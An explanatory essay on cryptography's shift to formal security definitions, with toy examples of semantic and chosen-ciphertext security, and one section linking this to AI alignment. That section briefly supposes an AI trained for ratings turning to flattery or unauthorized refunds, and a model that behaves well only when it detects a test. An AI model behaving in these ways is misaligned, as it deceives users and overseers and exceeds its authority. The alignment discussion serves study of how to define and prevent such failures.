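# Cryptography's move from patching attacks to provable security, and what it implies for theories of AI misalignment

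## What a security definition is and why AI researchers cite it

Cryptography is the study of how to communicate privately and authentically while other people try to listen in or interfere. Its oldest tool, the encryption scheme, uses a key to turn a message into unreadable ciphertext, which anyone with the right key can turn back into the message. For most of the field's history, nobody could say in mathematical terms what it meant for such a scheme to be secure. Around 1982, cryptographers began to define security first and then prove, under stated assumptions, that a scheme met the definition. This method is called provable security. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, cite the change as a precedent for their field.

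### How people judged ciphers before 1982

Phillip Rogaway's *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012) describes how cryptographers designed schemes before provable security. A designer recognized a problem, devised a scheme and waited to see whether anyone found an interesting attack. When someone did, the designer revised the scheme and tried again. People had confidence in a cipher because smart people had failed to break it, and according to Rogaway's *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004), there was no way to gain more confidence than that.

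*New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) recounts that mathematicians in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries often argued for a cipher's strength by counting its possible keys. Codebreakers kept breaking ciphers defended this way, so mathematical proof fell into disrepute and attack by skilled codebreakers became the accepted test.

Having many possible keys does not by itself make a cipher secure. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with a fixed substitute, so it has 26! possible keys, roughly 4 × 10²⁶. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the Bell Labs mathematician Claude Shannon calculated that a machine trying one key every microsecond would need trillions of years to find the right one. But codebreakers don't try the keys one by one. Counting how often each letter occurs in 200 letters of ciphertext cuts the candidates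 by a factor of about 10¹², and the codebreaker can then test guesses about single letters. Shannon thought the problem was general: designers built ciphers to resist all the known methods, and codebreakers then found new ones. Repairing a cipher against one attack does not show that it will resist the next.

### What Shannon, Diffie and Hellman had already supplied

Shannon gave a very strong definition of secrecy. An eavesdropper has some probability in mind for each possible message before intercepting anything. A scheme has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext changes none of those probabilities. In symbols, P(M | E) = P(M) for every message M and ciphertext E. The definition sets no limit on the eavesdropper's time or computing power.

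Suppose the only possible messages are "yes" and "no". One key turns "yes" into 0 and "no" into 1, and the other does the reverse. Someone who sees a 0 but does not know which of the two equally likely keys was used learns nothing about the message. Secrecy of this kind requires at least as many keys as messages. Every message must be able to produce any ciphertext that can occur, since otherwise seeing that ciphertext would rule some message out. Two messages cannot produce the same ciphertext under the same key, since the receiver could not then decipher it. So each message needs a different key to produce that ciphertext. In practice this means a one-time pad, which combines the message with a random key of the same length, and Diffie and Hellman judged that impractical for most purposes.

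Diffie and Hellman proposed public-key encryption, in which each user publishes an enciphering key and keeps a separate deciphering key secret. Two strangers can then write to each other privately without first meeting to agree on a key. Perfect secrecy is impossible here because the public key determines the secret one, so an eavesdropper with unlimited time could find it by searching. Diffie and Hellman therefore asked for computational security, meaning that a break is possible in principle but would take an infeasible amount of computation. They also sorted attacks by what the codebreaker has: ciphertexts alone, pairs of messages and ciphertexts, or the ciphertexts of messages that the codebreaker chose.

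Diffie and Hellman's "New Directions in Cryptography" does not define what counts as a break. Its central condition is that nobody can feasibly derive, from the public enciphering algorithm, an easily computed equivalent of the secret deciphering algorithm. A scheme that meets this condition could be changed to send the first half of every message unencrypted and encrypt only the second half. The changed scheme would still meet the condition, because the deciphering algorithm is as hard to derive as before, but anyone who intercepted a message could read half of it.

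Secure encryption is surprisingly hard to define by intuition. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell have often asked students to try, and their textbook, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, goes through the usual answers. If the definition requires only that no adversary can find the key, a scheme that ignores its key and outputs the plain message passes. Requiring that no adversary can recover the whole message still allows a scheme that reveals 90 percent of it. Such a scheme would be useless for an employment contract, where most of the text is standard and only the salary is secret. Even if a scheme hides every digit of the salary, the ciphertext might still reveal whether the salary is above $100,000.

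Shannon had also considered how one might prove the security of ciphers with short keys. He suggested building a cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem "known to be laborious", such as a large and complex system of simultaneous equations, but he found the relevant ideas hard to define precisely enough for theorems. Diffie and Hellman came closer with a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line, which relied on the apparent difficulty of computing logarithms modulo a large prime number. With a 200-bit prime, the honest users needed at most 400 multiplications for each step, while computing a logarithm by the best method then known took about 10³⁰ operations. But they had no proof that an eavesdropper needed to compute logarithms to find the key.

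In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali combined a definition, a scheme and a proof for public-key encryption. Rogaway warns that this date simplifies the history, because Manuel Blum and Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, were doing similar work at nearly the same time on a different problem, what it means to generate random-looking bits. Their problem is the easier example to start with.

### The parts of a definition

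In Katz and Lindell's template for security definitions, a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". An adversary is any algorithm that tries to defeat the scheme within stated limits on computing time and access. Using the template requires a type of object, an attack model, a winning condition and a measure of success.

Blum, Micali and Yao's problem concerns a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one, for example from 100 bits to 200. That is all the object's type specifies, so the output need not look random. Rogaway's example is the function G that outputs 200 zeros whatever the seed, which is useless but still counts as a generator. He insists on separating an object's type from its security goal, because one must say what an object is before saying what it is supposed to do.

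The attack model is the part of the definition that specifies what the adversary may see and do. For a generator, the adversary can press a button as often as it likes, and each press yields a 200-bit string. The definition doesn't restrict how the adversary uses the strings. Katz and Lindell regard this as essential, because designers who tried to foresee an attacker's strategy have always failed.

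The winning condition is the part that fixes what counts as a successful attack. Here the adversary has to work out which of two games it is playing:

- **Game 1.** Each press draws a fresh random seed s and returns G(s).
- **Game 0.** Each press returns a fresh, truly random 200-bit string.

At the end, the adversary guesses which game it is in, answering 1 for Game 1 and 0 otherwise. Cryptographers use the term "security game" for a formal experiment of this kind, with an attack model and a winning condition.

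The score is the adversary's advantage, which measures how much better it does than blind guessing:

advantage = Pr[answers 1 in Game 1] − Pr[answers 1 in Game 0]

The subtraction removes any credit for luck. An adversary that always answers 1 has advantage 0, and so does one that flips a coin.

An obvious test for the all-zeros generator is to press the button once and answer 1 if the string is all zeros and 0 otherwise. In Game 1 the string is always all zeros, so the test answers 1 with probability 1. In Game 0 the string is random, so the test answers 1 with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰. The advantage is therefore 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is practically 1, so G is a bad generator under the definition.

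Every generator, even a good one, loses to an adversary patient enough to compute the output for all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, press the button once, and answer 1 if the string is on its list. In Game 1 the string is always there. In Game 0 a random string is on the list with probability at most 2¹⁰⁰/2²⁰⁰, or 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the advantage is again almost 1. A workable definition can therefore require only that every *efficient* adversary has *negligible* advantage. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the length of the seed. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c. These definitions require a generator that accepts seeds of every length. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare popularized an alternative, concrete security, which leaves both words undefined. The cryptographer states how much advantage an adversary can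 get with a given amount of time and number of queries, and the user decides whether that is small enough.

### Hardness assumptions and reductions

Nobody has proved unconditionally that any generator is secure in this sense. As Katz and Lindell explain, such proofs for most of modern cryptography would first require answering questions about computation that researchers seem far from resolving. Cryptographers instead start from a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that some computational problem has no efficient solution. One such assumption is that nobody can efficiently compute logarithms modulo a large, well-chosen prime.

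Katz and Lindell prefer assuming that a simple, precisely stated problem is hard to assuming that the scheme itself is secure, which would make the proof trivial. Others can more easily study such a problem and try to refute the assumption, and many schemes can rest on the same one. Diffie and Hellman already noted that a cipher needs a problem that is hard in the typical case, for nearly every key a user might draw, whereas complexity theory mostly deals with the worst case.

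A reduction links the assumption to the scheme by proving that any successful attack on the scheme can be turned into a solution to the problem assumed to be hard. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, describes the reduction as code wrapped around an attack program. If a program P breaks a protocol built on RSA, a widely used public-key function, then wrapping P in this code produces a program that breaks RSA itself. Anyone who believes that RSA is unbreakable must then conclude that P does not exist.

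A short reduction shows that a simple cipher is secure if its generator is. Two people share a random 100-bit seed s, and the sender encrypts a 200-bit message by adding G(s) to it bit by bit, so that a 1 in G(s) flips the message bit and a 0 leaves it alone. With the all-zeros generator, this cipher would send every message unencrypted. Suppose an efficient program P picks two messages, receives the ciphertext of one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and names the right one with probability ½ + δ. The wrapper uses P to play the generator's game. It presses the button once to get a string Y, tosses a coin to choose one of P's two messages, adds Y to it and gives P the result. The wrapper answers 1 if P names the right message and 0 otherwise. In Game 1, Y is an output of the generator, so P is attacking the real cipher and the wrapper answers 1 with probability ½ + δ. In Game 0, Y is a random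 string as long as the message, so the cipher is a one-time pad, and by Shannon's result P is right exactly half the time. The wrapper therefore has advantage δ against the generator. If every efficient adversary has negligible advantage against the generator, δ must be negligible.

Bellare finds the term "provable security" somewhat misleading, because writing the definition, the most important step, proves nothing, and the proof that follows is conditional. He also points out that a protocol built from a sound component can still be insecure. For example, a designer can take a sound block cipher (a cipher for short, fixed-length blocks), use it to encrypt each block of a long message separately, and leak partial information about the message. A reduction rules out mistakes of this kind. People still trust RSA because skilled attackers have failed to break it, but they now need that kind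 of trust only for a few simple problems, not for every protocol built on them.

Rogaway argues that definitions would be worth having even without proofs, since they help people find attacks. His example is dual counter mode, a scheme the US National Security Agency released for encrypting and authenticating messages in one operation. He read the specification and broke the scheme in less than a day, and three other cryptographers also broke it right away. He credits their knowledge of the formal definition, which had appeared shortly before. He may well be right, but these cryptographers were also specialists in attacking such schemes, and we can't tell from this episode which explains their speed.

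### The question for AI

Rogaway suspected in 2012 that definitions could change the character of other fields too. AI alignment is a natural candidate, because much practical safety work resembles the way cipher designers used to patch their ciphers after each attack. Testers find a way a system misbehaves, its developers train the behaviour away, and the process repeats when someone reports another problem.

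AI researchers are trying to prevent misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of ends that its developers or users did not intend. They worry that case-by-case patches will fail under strong optimization pressure, meaning a strong search for outcomes that score well on some measure. For example, a company might train a customer-service system to earn high ratings from customers. A weak search would probably find that helping people raises the ratings, but a stronger one may find that flattery or unauthorized refunds raise them more. Good behaviour under the weak search is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour under the strong one, much as a cipher's survival against known attacks was poor evidence that it would survive new ones.

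Some researchers in agent foundations, which seeks mathematical accounts of agency, goals and optimization as a basis for alignment, conclude that the field needs a general definition comparable to the cryptographers'. John Wentworth has argued for something of this kind. These researchers want a single formal theory of goals and optimization that would cover every form of misalignment, including forms nobody has seen yet. Other researchers would rather write a separate formal threat model for each kind of failure or attack, usually as a security game with its own attack model and winning condition. One game might concern a user who tries to extract dangerous instructions from a model, and another a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

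A threat model and a unified account of misalignment differ most in the first part of the definition, which specifies the type of object it applies to. For a pseudorandom generator, this part took one line. A threat model can often treat the AI system as a black box that maps inputs to outputs, and this part is then nearly as short. A unified account has to specify which mathematical objects have goals and which properties give them those goals, and researchers have not agreed on an answer.

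## Semantic security: the first definition of secrecy for public-key encryption

Early public-key encryption relied on trapdoor functions. Anyone can compute such a function, but inverting it is infeasible without a secret, called the trapdoor. To send a message m, the sender looks up the receiver's published function E and computes E(m). This involves no randomness, so the same message always produces the same ciphertext.

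RSA, for example, raises the message to a published power and keeps the remainder after division by a published number N, the product of two secret primes. Suppose N is 77 (7 × 11), the power is 7, and 2 stands for "yes" and 3 for "no". Then "yes" becomes 2⁷ = 128, which leaves the remainder 51, and "no" becomes 3⁷ = 2187, which leaves 31. An eavesdropper who sees 31 can encrypt both answers with the public key and see that "no" matches, without inverting the function. The attack works just as well when N has hundreds of digits. *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems* (Sloan, 1986) makes the same point about any small set of messages, such as the numbers from 0 to 10.

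### Why a function that is hard to invert is not enough

In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) described two weaknesses of trapdoor functions. A function that is hard to invert on random numbers may be easy to invert on English sentences, and a function that hides a message as a whole may reveal every other bit of it. They compared such a function to a handkerchief over the face, behind which you would still recognize your mother and could see a stranger's height and hair colour. They wanted two people to be able to play poker over the telephone, where learning even the colour of a hidden card would spoil the game. Richard Lipton had already found a one-bit leak of this kind in a telephone poker scheme by the inventors of RSA.

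A reduction did not necessarily rule out such leaks. Michael Rabin had proposed encrypting m as the remainder of m² after division by N, and he had proved that anyone who could find square roots for even a small share of these numbers could factor N. To see why, suppose N is 77 and you pick 10 at random. Its square, 100, leaves remainder 23, which you give to a program that finds square roots. The squares of 10, 32, 45 and 67 all leave remainder 23, so the program has no information about which one you picked, and half the time it returns 32 or 45. If it returns 45, the difference 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7 with 77, and you have factored N.

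Goldwasser and Micali noticed that this proof needs a program that works on randomly chosen numbers. Real messages may be a tiny fraction of the numbers below N, and suppose a program can decode only those. If you square a real message, the program returns the message you already had. If you square some other number, almost certainly none of its roots is a message, and the program returns nothing. Someone could therefore read every real message without being able to factor N.

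Sending a single bit safely was also difficult. Putting the bit at an agreed position in an otherwise random number and encrypting the whole number can fail, because a function that is hard to invert may still reveal that bit. For example, cryptographers believe gˣ modulo a prime is hard to invert, but anyone can easily find the last bit of x from the result. Donald Johnson suggested choosing the position at random among 93 places and recording it in seven further bits. But a function that is hard to invert could still reveal those seven bits and one of the 93, which would give an eavesdropper slightly better than even odds of guessing the bit.

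Every deterministic public-key scheme leaks something. Whether the ciphertext E(m) is even or odd is a fact about the message m, and anyone who sees the ciphertext can check it. Sloan does not claim that this fact is interesting, but no deterministic scheme can meet a definition that forbids every leak, so the sender has to make random choices while encrypting. In *Proofs Probable* (Communications of the ACM), Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, recalls that this surprised many people.

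### Two definitions of the same secrecy

Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, gave two definitions of secrecy. The first, semantic security, requires that whatever an adversary can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, it can also efficiently compute without the ciphertext.

Suppose a bank sends encrypted letters about loan applications and approves nine in ten. Anyone can guess "approved" and be right 90 percent of the time, so an adversary who sees the ciphertext and does no better has not broken the encryption. The definition assumes that the adversary knows how likely each message is. The adversary examines the public key, picks any fact f(m) about the message m, receives the ciphertext and guesses f(m). Let p be the probability of the most likely value of f(m), which is the best success rate possible without the ciphertext. The scheme is semantically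 secure if no efficient adversary succeeds with probability noticeably greater than p, whatever the probabilities of the messages. This is Shannon's perfect secrecy with a limit on the adversary's computing power. Researchers later tried to copy semantic security for databases. The 1982 version was narrower, covering only yes-or-no facts that are easy to compute and messages that are all equally likely.

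The second definition, which Goldwasser and Micali called polynomial security and cryptographers now usually call indistinguishability, is a game with two messages:

1. The adversary receives the public key and names two messages, m₀ and m₁, of equal length.
2. A coin toss selects one of them, and the adversary receives its encryption.
3. The adversary answers m₀ or m₁.

The score is again the adversary's advantage, which here is how much more often it answers m₁ when the message is m₁ than when the message is m₀. A scheme meets the definition if every efficient adversary has negligible advantage. An adversary that guesses and compares has advantage 1 against the RSA example above. The messages must have equal length because encryption generally doesn't hide length. If a scheme encrypts "yes" and "no" letter by letter, the ciphertext's length reveals the answer, so the users have to pad the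 messages or agree on a one-bit code.

Semantic security describes what people want from encryption, but proving it directly looks very hard, because the proof would have to cover every possible distribution of messages and every possible fact about the message, including facts that no computer can calculate. The two-message game is easier to work with because the adversary's final answer is a single bit, which a reduction can easily use. The reduction for the cipher built from a pseudorandom generator already used this game. If the two definitions are equivalent, a cryptographer can prove that a cipher is semantically secure by proving that it is secure in the two-message game.

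Sloan proved that semantic security implies indistinguishability. Suppose an adversary can tell the encryptions of two messages apart, and people send only those two messages, each half the time. The adversary can then guess the message correctly more than half the time from the ciphertext, but only half the time without it, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

Goldwasser and Micali proved the other direction, which is harder. Suppose a program C predicts the bank's decisions from ciphertexts and is right 95 percent of the time. If we replace each ciphertext with an encryption of one fixed, unrelated letter, C's outputs can't depend on the real letter, so C is right at most 90 percent of the time. So for a fair share of letters, C's outputs on their encryptions must differ noticeably from its outputs on encryptions of the fixed letter. An adversary in the two-message game can find such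 a letter by encrypting candidates and counting C's outputs. It submits that letter and the fixed one as its two messages, runs C on the ciphertext it receives, and guesses whichever letter produces C's output more often. In Goldwasser and Micali's version of the proof, if C beats blind guessing by ε, the adversary gets an advantage of about ε/20. f can be any fact because the adversary never has to compute it.

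People now often use the term "semantic security" for the two-message game as well. Communications of the ACM, for example, describes the game and calls it semantic security.

### Sloan's comparison of three definitions

Andrew Yao had proposed a third definition, based on information theory. In it, Alice wants to send a long series of messages to Bob, who may already have their ciphertexts but not the key. The scheme is secure if having the ciphertexts doesn't reduce the number of bits that Alice must send him.

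Sloan, whose master's thesis Micali supervised, found that the three definitions are not equivalent in their original form. Goldwasser and Micali had allowed a scheme to take the distribution of messages as an input. Sloan used this to build a scheme that encrypts normally unless all strings of n bits are equally likely, in which case it leaves the all-zeros and all-ones strings unencrypted. An adversary in the two-message game can choose those two strings and win. But they occur so rarely that leaving them unencrypted hardly helps an adversary on average, so the scheme still satisfies semantic security and Yao's definition.

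Sloan required a single scheme to be secure for every distribution, without taking the distribution as an input. The scheme with the two weak strings then fails all three definitions, because one possible distribution contains only those strings. He also changed the kind of program that Alice and Bob may use in Yao's definition. With both changes, he could then prove the three definitions equivalent.

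Sloan credits Charles Rackoff with a step that connects Yao's definition to the two-message game. Suppose an adversary can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1 slightly better than chance. Alice has a long string of random bits, and Bob has the encryption of each bit. Alice tells him only whether each bit equals the next one, which takes one bit fewer than sending the whole string. This leaves two candidates, which differ in every position. Bob runs the adversary on all the ciphertexts and picks the candidate that agrees with more of its answers. If the string is long enough, he is almost certainly right. The ciphertexts therefore let Alice send one bit fewer, so the scheme fails Yao's definition too.

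Sloan thought the agreement among the three definitions was evidence that cryptographers had found the right definition. The evidence is weaker than it seems, since one of his reasons for preferring his repaired versions is that they are equivalent. He also has a practical reason, which is that cryptographers normally want a scheme to be secure whatever messages people send. All three definitions assume an adversary who only listens, so their agreement isn't evidence that the assumption is a good one. Rogaway holds more generally that cryptographers invent their definitions and could have invented different ones.

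### Encrypting a bit with N = 77

Goldwasser and Micali also built a scheme that meets the definition, based on the difference between squares and non-squares. A number is a square modulo N if it is the remainder when some whole number's square is divided by N. The receiver chooses two large secret primes and publishes their product N together with a non-square y. In a toy example, the primes are 7 and 11, so N is 77, and y is 6.

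To encrypt one bit, the sender picks a random number r that shares no factor with N. The ciphertext is r² for a 0 and y × r² for a 1, both modulo N. With r = 10:

- **Bit 0:** 10² = 100, which leaves 23.
- **Bit 1:** 6 × 23 = 138, which leaves 61.

With r = 2, the ciphertexts would be 4 and 24. There are 15 possible encryptions of 0, all squares, and 15 of 1, all non-squares. When N is large, each bit has so many possible encryptions that encrypting a guess and comparing is useless, because even a correct guess will almost never give the same ciphertext.

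The receiver decrypts using the factors. A number is a square modulo 77 exactly when it is a square both modulo 7 and modulo 11. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and the squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Dividing 23 by 7 and by 11 leaves 2 and 1, which are both squares, so the bit is 0. Dividing 61 leaves 5 and 6, which are both non-squares, so the bit is 1. Listing the squares is impossible for large primes, but the receiver can raise the number to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo each prime p. The result is 1 for a square and p − 1 for a non-square. For 61 and p = 7, this means computing 5³ = 125, which leaves 6, so 61 is a non-square. (Both of Goldwasser and Micali's papers print the decryption rule with 0 and 1 swapped, a slip that does no harm to the scheme.)

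The receiver must choose a y that is a non-square modulo both primes. Otherwise, anyone could read the message using the Jacobi symbol, which can be calculated quickly without knowing the primes. The symbol is +1 if a number is a square modulo both primes or neither, and −1 if it is a square modulo only one of them. For example, 3 is a non-square modulo 77, but it is a square modulo 11 and a non-square modulo 7. If the receiver published 3, every encryption of 0 would have the symbol +1 and every encryption of 1 the symbol −1. With 6, a non-square modulo both primes, every ciphertext has the symbol +1.

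### Turning an attack into a test for squares

The scheme's security depends only on the assumption that, without the factors of N, no efficient algorithm can decide whether a number with symbol +1 is a square. Gauss discussed this problem in 1801, and Goldwasser and Micali knew of no efficient solution. Anyone who can factor N can solve it, so the assumption is at least as strong as assuming that factoring is hard.

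The reduction starts from an adversary that can tell two messages apart, say 1011 and 0010, with advantage ε. It changes the first message into the second one bit at a time, from 1011 to 0011 to 0010. The adversary's rate of giving a particular answer differs by ε between the two messages, so it changes by at least ε/2 at one of the two steps. For messages of ℓ bits, some step changes the rate by at least ε/ℓ. Anyone can find this step by encrypting each string many times and counting the adversary's answers.

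Suppose it is the step from 0011 to 0010, where only the last bit changes. To test whether a number q is a square, we encrypt the first three bits, 001, as usual and put q in the last position. The result encrypts 0011 if q is a non-square and 0010 if q is a square. The adversary's answer therefore gives a slight indication of whether q is a square.

To make the indication reliable, one repeats the trial many times, multiplying q by a fresh random square each time. The product is a random square if q is a square and a random non-square otherwise. One then compares how often the adversary gives each answer in these trials with how often it does so when the last position holds a known square. If the rates match, q is a square, and if they clearly differ, it is a non-square. An adversary with even a small advantage therefore provides an almost certain test for every q, which contradicts the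 assumption.

The multiplication trick also meets Diffie and Hellman's demand for a problem that is hard in the typical case. For any given N, an algorithm that recognizes squares slightly better than chance on average can be used to build one that recognizes nearly all of them with near certainty. So if some cases are hard, random cases are hard too. The scheme also publishes a non-square y, which the adversary in the hardness assumption doesn't have. Goldwasser and Micali proved that a randomly chosen y doesn't make squares any easier to recognize.

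### The cost of the scheme

Each bit of the message becomes a number about as long as N. If N has 2,048 bits, a one-kilobyte message grows to about two megabytes. Decryption is also slow, because the receiver has to test a large number for every bit of the message.

Rogaway (2016), who studied under Micali at MIT in the 1980s, recalls in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* that cryptographers there had little interest in practical concerns. But semantic security didn't require inefficient encryption. Blum and Goldwasser (1985), in *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information*, presented what they described as the first scheme to combine this kind of secrecy with efficiency. Its security rested on the difficulty of factoring.

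### How much the definition covers

Like the definition of a secure generator, semantic security does not specify the adversary's method, so it covers even an algorithm designed after seeing the public key. It also covers every partial fact about the message, regardless of why anyone would want to know it.

Goldwasser and Micali counted correct guesses in the adversary's favor even when she could not confirm them. With RSA, an eavesdropper can check a guess by encrypting it. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme prevents this check, but they reasoned that an eavesdropper who understands a message is dangerous even if she can't prove what it says. Rogaway recommends this kind of pessimism. In his experience, a simple definition that gives the adversary generous credit is often more useful than a complicated one meant to model real attackers faithfully.

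The definition's guarantee covers only pairs of messages that the adversary can find efficiently from the public key, so it doesn't cover messages that contain the secret key. Sloan points out that Goldwasser and Micali's reduction no longer works if someone encrypts the secret key, which designers of larger protocols sometimes want to do.

Secrecy is also only one of the things people need from cryptography. Kerberos, an MIT system that lets computers on a network confirm each other's identity, relied on encryption to do this. Rogaway told one of its leading developers that Kerberos might be trivial to break even if its encryption were semantically secure, because encryption was the wrong tool for proving identity.

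The attack model is also narrow, since it covers only an eavesdropper who listens and computes. Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged at the end of their 1982 paper that their scheme was not secure against an adversary who takes part as a user, changes other people's messages in transit (multiplying a ciphertext by y flips the hidden bit), or can use the decoding equipment.

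## Chosen-ciphertext security: how the first definition was strengthened

In the toy version of Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, where N is 77 and the published non-square is 6, one encryption of the bit 0 is 23. Anyone who intercepts this ciphertext can multiply it by 6 to get 138, which is 61 modulo 77, an encryption of 1. The receiver then gets the wrong bit, even though the interceptor doesn't know the original one. Multiplying 61 by 6 changes the bit back, since the result is 58 modulo 77, a square, which encrypts 0. To hide where the new ciphertext came from, the interceptor can also multiply it by a random square such as 4, which turns 61 into 13, another encryption of 1. A scheme is malleable if an adversary can change a ciphertext so that the hidden message changes in a predictable way.

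Semantic security doesn't rule this out, because an adversary can flip an encrypted bit without learning anything about it. In *Non-Malleability*, Dwork and Naor show the harm with a coin-flipping protocol. Alice and Bob each encrypt a random bit with a judge's public key. The judge decrypts both bits and announces 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. Bob can't read Alice's bit, but he can still control the result. If he multiplies her ciphertext by a random square and submits the product as his own, the bits always agree. If he also multiplies by 6, they always differ.

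### Underbidding a sealed bid

Shoup (1998), in *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters*, observes that engineers think of encryption as a secure envelope and design protocols accordingly. He shows that unmodified RSA falls far short of this. Suppose Alice bids 20 for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder, again using N = 77 and the power 7. She sends 48, the remainder when 20⁷ is divided by 77. A competitor multiplies 48 by 73 modulo 77 and gets 39, which decrypts to 18, 10 percent below Alice's bid.

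The number 73 is the encryption of 9/10. Modulo 77, dividing by 10 is the same as multiplying by 54, because 10 × 54 = 540, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. So 9/10 becomes 9 × 54, which leaves 24, and encrypting 24 gives 24⁷, which leaves 73. The competitor can work this out from the public key before anyone has bid. He only needs to assume that Alice bids in multiples of 10, so that 90 percent of her bid is a whole number.

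RSA isn't semantically secure, but semantically secure schemes can fail in the same way. If Alice uses Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, she encrypts her bid one binary digit at a time, and the competitor can flip any digit. If he is sure she will bid between 64 and 127, he can lower her bid by 64 by flipping the first of its seven digits, which must be 1.

Suppose the auctioneer replies to each bidder to confirm the amount. The competitor learns that he has bid 18 and divides by 0.9 to get Alice's bid. The auctioneer would have refused to decrypt her bid for him, but did decrypt a disguised version of it. Similarly, with Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, anyone who learns that 61 hides a 1 knows that 23 hides a 0. Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack, because the adversary chooses ciphertexts and learns what they decrypt to.

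### Rabin's scheme and the attack inside its proof

The same kind of attack does more damage to Rabin's squaring scheme, which he published in 1979. *Public-key Cryptosystems Provably Secure against Chosen Ciphertext Attacks* credits Rabin with the first scheme whose security rested on a reduction to a well-defined problem. Rabin had proved that a program for finding square roots can be used to factor N, and the receiver's decryption procedure is such a program. An adversary can square a random number and send the result to the receiver as a ciphertext. If the receiver reveals the decryption, the adversary can factor N half the time. The factors are the secret key, so the adversary can then read every message sent to that receiver.

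The receiver could stop this attack by refusing to reveal a root that doesn't look like a real message. But the decryption procedure would then decode only real messages, which makes it the limited kind of program that Goldwasser and Micali had worried about. Such a program is no help in factoring, so the proof would no longer apply. According to Naor and Yung, Blum and Goldwasser's efficient scheme has the same problem as Rabin's, because the basis of its security also makes it vulnerable.

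### From lunchtime attacks to one forbidden ciphertext

Rabin's scheme is an extreme case of a general difficulty. To prove a scheme secure against chosen-ciphertext attack, one has to build a program that runs the adversary and answers its decryption requests. But if the program could decrypt everything by itself, it would gain nothing from the adversary. Cryptographers in the 1980s avoided this difficulty by making the sender prove, in a live exchange with the receiver, that she already knew the message, so that decrypting it gave an adversary no new information. Naor and Yung compare this to a telephone conversation, whereas public-key encryption was supposed to work like mail.

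In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung showed how to defend against a chosen-ciphertext attack with a single message from sender to receiver. The receiver publishes two encryption keys. The sender encrypts the message under both and attaches a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof, which shows that both ciphertexts contain the same message without revealing anything else. The receiver checks the proof and then decrypts either ciphertext. In the security proof, a wrapper program runs the adversary to try to break the encryption under one key. Because one secret key is enough for decryption, the wrapper can hold the secret key for the other and use it to answer the adversary's decryption requests.

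Naor and Yung's adversary loses access to decryption before it receives the ciphertext it has to break. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack, after an insider who uses the decryption machine while everyone else is at lunch. In *Non-Interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof of Knowledge and Chosen Ciphertext Attack* (presented in 1991, published in 1992), Rackoff and Simon called the time limit artificial, because real attackers can learn about ciphertexts by appearing to take part in a system honestly, both before and after intercepting a message. Alice's competitor, for example, sends his altered bid after he has seen hers.

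Some limit is still necessary, because an adversary who could have the intercepted ciphertext itself decrypted would defeat any scheme. Rackoff and Simon mostly worked with a model in which the receiver's answers go only to the apparent sender of each message. They also described a stronger attack, in which the adversary can have any ciphertext decrypted except the intercepted one, and this became the standard. Their scheme required every sender to have a key issued by a trusted centre.

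Dolev, Dwork and Naor, in *Non-Malleable Cryptography*, first published in 1991, removed both requirements. Their new definition, non-malleability, also lets the adversary win by turning a ciphertext into a different one whose message is related to the original, as 18 is related to 20, even if it learns neither message. An exact copy of the ciphertext doesn't count, since no encryption scheme can prevent copying. The judge in the coin-flipping protocol would have to reject duplicates.

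Their scheme uses digital signatures, which a sender makes with a secret signing key and anyone can check with a public verification key. For each message, the sender creates a new pair of signature keys. The receiver has already published a list of pairs of encryption keys, one pair for each binary digit of a verification key, and each digit determines which key in its pair the sender uses. If the verification key begins 101, the sender uses the second key of the first pair, the first key of the second pair and the second key of the third. She encrypts the message under every selected key, proves that all the ciphertexts encrypt the same message, and signs the result.

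An adversary who wants to alter the ciphertext can keep the verification key or replace it. If he keeps it, he can't sign anything new. If he replaces it, at least one digit changes, so he needs an encryption of the related message under a key that the sender didn't use, and the original ciphertext doesn't help him produce one.

### The game

Chosen-ciphertext security, as cryptographers now usually define it, is the two-message game with decryption requests added:

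1. The receiver generates a pair of keys, and the adversary gets the public one.
2. The adversary submits ciphertexts and receives their decryptions. It may construct them in any way it likes, including ways that no honest sender would use.
3. The adversary names two messages of equal length. A coin toss selects one, and the adversary receives its encryption, the target.
4. The adversary submits more ciphertexts and receives their decryptions. The only ciphertext it may not submit is the target.
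5. The adversary says which message the target contains.

A scheme is secure if every efficient adversary has negligible advantage. Without the fourth step, the game models the lunchtime attack, and without the second step as well, it is the original game of Goldwasser and Micali. An adversary can break their scheme in the full game with one decryption query. It chooses the messages 0 and 1, receives the ciphertext 23, and submits 61, an encryption of the opposite bit. It learns that 61 decrypts to 1 and answers 0, with advantage 1.

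Few real systems decrypt whatever a stranger sends and return the result. But Communications of the ACM's *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?* points out that a receiver's reactions may show whether a ciphertext is valid or contains a particular message. An adversary who gets full decryptions can work out this information, so a scheme that is secure in the game is also secure against these smaller leaks.

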